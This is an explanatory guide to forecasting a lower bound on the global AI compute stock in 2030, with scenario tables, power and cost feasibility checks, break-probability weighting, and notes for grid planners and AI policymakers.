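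Recent growth rates do not settle the question either, because the further slowdown Epoch AI sees in compute additions is not statistically significant. *AI in 2030* takes continued growth as its baseline and looks for causes that could break the trend. Epoch AI considers the most credible causes to be a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, supply bottlenecks and the automation of AI research, the last of which could speed up growth. If a range is built from causes like these, forecasters can at least tell which assumption to revise when the evidence changes.

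### A procedure

1. Name the quantity, the unit and the date, and say whether retired chips count.
2. Start from capacity that is already installed or under construction.
3. Vary spending and efficiency separately.
4. Add shocks, each with a depth and a duration.
5. Allow for causes that tend to occur together, or that offset each other.
6. Check each case against the power and money it would need, and drop those that fail.
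7. Give each remaining case a probability, and read the bound from the result.

The example below applies this to the world's compute stock at the end of 2030. It counts every AI chip ever sold, as Epoch AI's database does. If chips last four years, the capacity still in service would be 60 million H100-equivalents lower in every case.

### The starting point

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the compute stock to grow about threefold during the year, as it had in 2025. That would take it from 20 million to 60 million H100-equivalents. Later data suggest slightly less growth. Companies added about 13 million in 2025, and if additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they added 33 million that year and the stock reached 53 million.

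The other main input is the yearly gain in compute per dollar, which for total spending is probably nearer 39% than 30%, given Epoch AI's newer estimate for chips alone. This faster improvement almost offsets the lower starting stock. With flat spending, the original inputs of 60 million, 40 million and 30% give 382 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and the updated ones give 374 million, so the original, rounder figures are good enough.

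Much of the growth over the next two years can be estimated from projects under construction, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion site alone should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Goldman Sachs expects companies to install 20 GW of AI data centres in 2026 and 35 GW in 2027, and considers about 35 GW of its 2028 forecast relatively low-risk. If 20 GW holds 40 million H100-equivalents and compute per watt rises 30% a year, these projects would bring the stock to about 270 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028.

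This is a strong expectation but not a lower bound, because a company can finish a building and still cancel its chip order. It shows how severe a low case must be to fall below 270 million in 2030.

### Spending and efficiency

With these inputs, the stock at the end of 2030, in millions of H100-equivalents, is:

60 + 40 × (s₁p + s₂p² + s₃p³ + s₄p⁴)

Here s₁ to s₄ are spending in 2027 to 2030 as multiples of spending in 2026, and p is the yearly improvement in compute per dollar. If spending halves in 2027 and stays there, every s is 0.5, and with p at 1.3 the stock reaches about 220 million. If spending stays at its 2026 level, the stock reaches about 380 million. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they are 100, 250, 625 and 1,560 million, and the stock reaches 2.6 billion.

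The table varies spending and efficiency separately. The 15% column represents a future in which expensive memory absorbs half the usual gain.

| Spending from 2027 | Compute per dollar up 15% a year | Up 30% a year | Up 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 175 million | 220 million | 300 million |
| Flat | 290 million | 380 million | 540 million |
| Growing 25% a year | 490 million | 680 million | 1,010 million |

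The least likely combinations are low spending with slow gains in compute per dollar and high spending with fast gains. In a slump, chip sellers would have spare capacity and large profit margins to cut, so compute per dollar would probably improve faster. In a boom, memory makers can charge more, which would slow the improvement. These price changes tend to offset changes in spending, so the range for compute is narrower than the range for spending.

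Other causes make each other more likely. A war over Taiwan would probably bring a financial crash, so a forecaster should not multiply their separate probabilities. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of both would be 1% if they were unrelated, but 5% if a war had a 50% chance of bringing a crash.

Treating every cause as linked is just as wrong. In 2024, Berkeley Lab set the low end of its range by giving every uncertain input its lowest value at once. If four inputs are independent and each has a 10% chance of falling below its low value, the chance that all four do is one in 10,000.

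A forecast that includes a shock should specify how long it lasts as well as how deep it is. Suppose spending rises 50% in 2027 and halves in 2028. If it stays at the 2028 level through 2030, the stock will reach 340 million by the end of 2030. If it instead recovers to about 1.1 times its 2026 level in 2029 and to its 2027 level by 2030, the stock will reach about 460 million.

### Does the top case survive?

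Epoch AI estimates that the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 need 30 GW, or 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overheads. Newer chips need less power per H100-equivalent. If compute per watt rises 30% a year, H100-equivalents sold in 2026 will need about 0.92 kilowatts each, or 37 GW for 40 million. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the watts bought per dollar have stayed roughly constant, so a flat budget would add about 37 GW every year.

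The next table adds two cases between flat spending and the recent trend. World spending starts at $1 trillion in 2026, and world output reaches $139 trillion in 2030. The power figures include older chips, running at full load.

| Case | Stock (millions) | Power (GW) | Spending in 2030 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending halves | 220 | 140 | $0.5 trillion | 0.4% |
| Spending stays flat | 380 | 215 | $1.0 trillion | 0.7% |
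| Spending up 50% in 2027, then 25% a year | 810 | 390 | $2.9 trillion | 2.1% |
| Spending up 50% a year | 1,170 | 520 | $5.1 trillion | 3.6% |
| Additions up 2.5-fold a year | 2,600 | 1,040 | $13.7 trillion | 10% |

The last case would need almost as much power as the generating capacity of the United States, and about half of that power would have to be added in 2030 alone. The conversion may be too high, because it gives 37 GW for 2026, while Goldman forecasts 20 GW. Scaling every figure down to match Goldman's forecast still leaves about 560 GW. If efficiency improves 40% a year, as Epoch AI finds for leading chips, the case needs about 720 GW. None of these amounts looks feasible in four years.

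It would also require too much money, since $13.7 trillion would be about two-fifths of all investment worldwide. The 2.5-fold trend could still last through 2027, when it would need about 38 GW on Goldman's scale, close to the 35 GW the bank expects. From 2028 it would far exceed anything companies are planning.

Spending growth of 50% a year is the highest case worth keeping in the range. On Goldman's scale, it would require about 280 GW in total, including 100 GW installed in 2030. It would also require either much higher income from AI or more lending than JPMorgan thinks hyperscalers can get. This would be difficult, but governments and companies would have four years to prepare.

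### Weighting the cases

One way to turn the cases into a range is to estimate the chance each year that growth in spending breaks. No source measures this chance for AI, so the estimate has to be a judgement, but two simple calculations can guide it.

World chip sales had two serious busts between 1990 and 2010, or one every ten years, which suggests about a 10% chance of one each year. The other calculation uses Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened. After n years without a break, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for one in the next year. AI compute has grown rapidly for four years, from 2023 to 2026, so the chance is one in six, or 17%, by this rule.

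The chance should be lower for 2027 because companies have already ordered much of that year's equipment. It should be higher afterwards because they are running short of their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at five hyperscalers was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The example uses 10% for 2027 and 20% for each later year.

Before a break, spending grows 50% in 2027 and 25% a year after that. Half of the breaks leave spending flat until the end of 2030, and the other half cut it by 50%. If no break comes, spending has a one-in-four chance of growing 50% every year.

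| Year of the break | Chance | Stock if spending goes flat | Stock if spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 380 million | 220 million |
| 2028 | 18% | 540 million | 340 million |
| 2029 | 14% | 640 million | 450 million |
| 2030 | 12% | 740 million | 600 million |

The remaining 46% is the chance of no break, with a stock of 810 million or, in the faster case, 1,170 million.

Adding up the probabilities, starting from the lowest outcome, gives a 5% chance of 220 million, a 14% chance of 340 million or less and a 19% chance of 380 million or less, so the 10th percentile is 340 million. The median is 740 million and the 90th percentile is 1,170 million.

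These figures still treat the starting stock and compute per dollar as known. Suppose error in the first could change the result by a factor of 1.3 either way, and error in the second by a factor of 1.4. If the errors are unrelated, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. The 10th percentile is 2.2 times below the median, so the combined factor is:

e^√((ln 2.2)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.4)²) ≈ 2.4

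This lowers the bound to about 300 million H100-equivalents, and the same method raises the 90th percentile to about 1.4 billion. Even the bottom of this 80% range is five times the stock at the end of 2026.

The chance of a break affects the range much more than measurement errors do. Halving that chance in every year would raise the 10th percentile, before measurement errors are included, from 340 million to 450 million. Setting the chance at 20% for 2027 and 30% for later years would lower the percentile to 220 million.

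The model is also crude because it leaves out recoveries before 2030, which would raise the lower bound, and shocks that cut additions by more than half, which would lower it. A war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs in 2027 could leave the stock below 200 million. A forecaster who puts the chance of such a war above a few per cent should add it as a separate case.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is probably to assume that flat electricity use means flat compute, because governments and the press focus more on electricity. If electricity use stayed level for four years while compute per watt rose 30% a year, compute in use would still grow 2.9-fold.

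Some forecasters subtract an efficiency gain from demand without allowing for the extra use that lower prices would bring. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the same tasks would need 67% less compute. But total compute use would fall by only 20% with a price elasticity of demand of 0.8, and would rise by 25% with an elasticity of 1.2. Forecasters who base a low case on better algorithms should state the elasticity they assume.

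A short pause in spending lowers the 2030 stock much less than a lasting one. If spending is flat in 2027 and then follows the growth path above, one year late, the stock reaches about 650 million in 2030. If spending instead stays flat through 2030, the stock reaches 380 million. A forecaster should therefore extend a pause only with a reason to think it will last, and the limits on power and money are better reasons than a weak quarter.

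Even a well-built low case can mislead if its probability isn't stated. 380 million could be one forecaster's worst case and another's central estimate. In the example above, it has about a one-in-five chance of being too high, so it is a poor choice for anyone who wants a safe lower bound.

### Grid planners and AI policymakers

A grid planner needs to know the peak load in a particular area, often ten years ahead, because a transmission line takes about that long to complete. World totals are of limited use for this. Suppose developers propose ten data centres of equal size in a region, each with an even chance of being built. A planner who serves one of them has to accept a lower bound of zero. If the projects are independent, a planner who serves all ten can be about 95% sure that at least three will be built. But if they all depend on the same lender or the same customer, they could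 all fail together, and the lower bound for the region falls towards zero.

The right percentile depends on the costs of building too little and too much. If each gigawatt of shortage costs U and each unused gigawatt costs V, the planner minimises the expected cost by building up to the percentile U/(U + V). If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, that is the 75th percentile. The lower bound is the amount of new capacity that will almost certainly find customers. Beyond that amount, a utility should ask developers to guarantee payment, as AEP Ohio does, so that households do not pay for lines nobody uses.

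An AI policymaker is more concerned with what AI systems will be able to do, and how soon. The upper end of the range matters most for this purpose, because preparing too late for dangerous abilities could do far more harm than preparing too early. The policymaker also needs a forecast of the leading developers' research and training compute, which could grow quickly for a while even if the world total barely grew.

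A lower bound on compute is not a lower bound on AI's abilities, so a low one doesn't show that policymakers have plenty of time. Whitfill and colleagues' online tool converts any path of compute or spending into a forecast of AI's time horizon. In their formula, the time horizon grows about as fast as compute, so if a developer's compute grew fivefold over four years, the time horizon would grow only about fivefold too. But METR's latest measurements show it growing tenfold in a single year. A policymaker who needs a lower bound on AI's abilities should forecast them separately.
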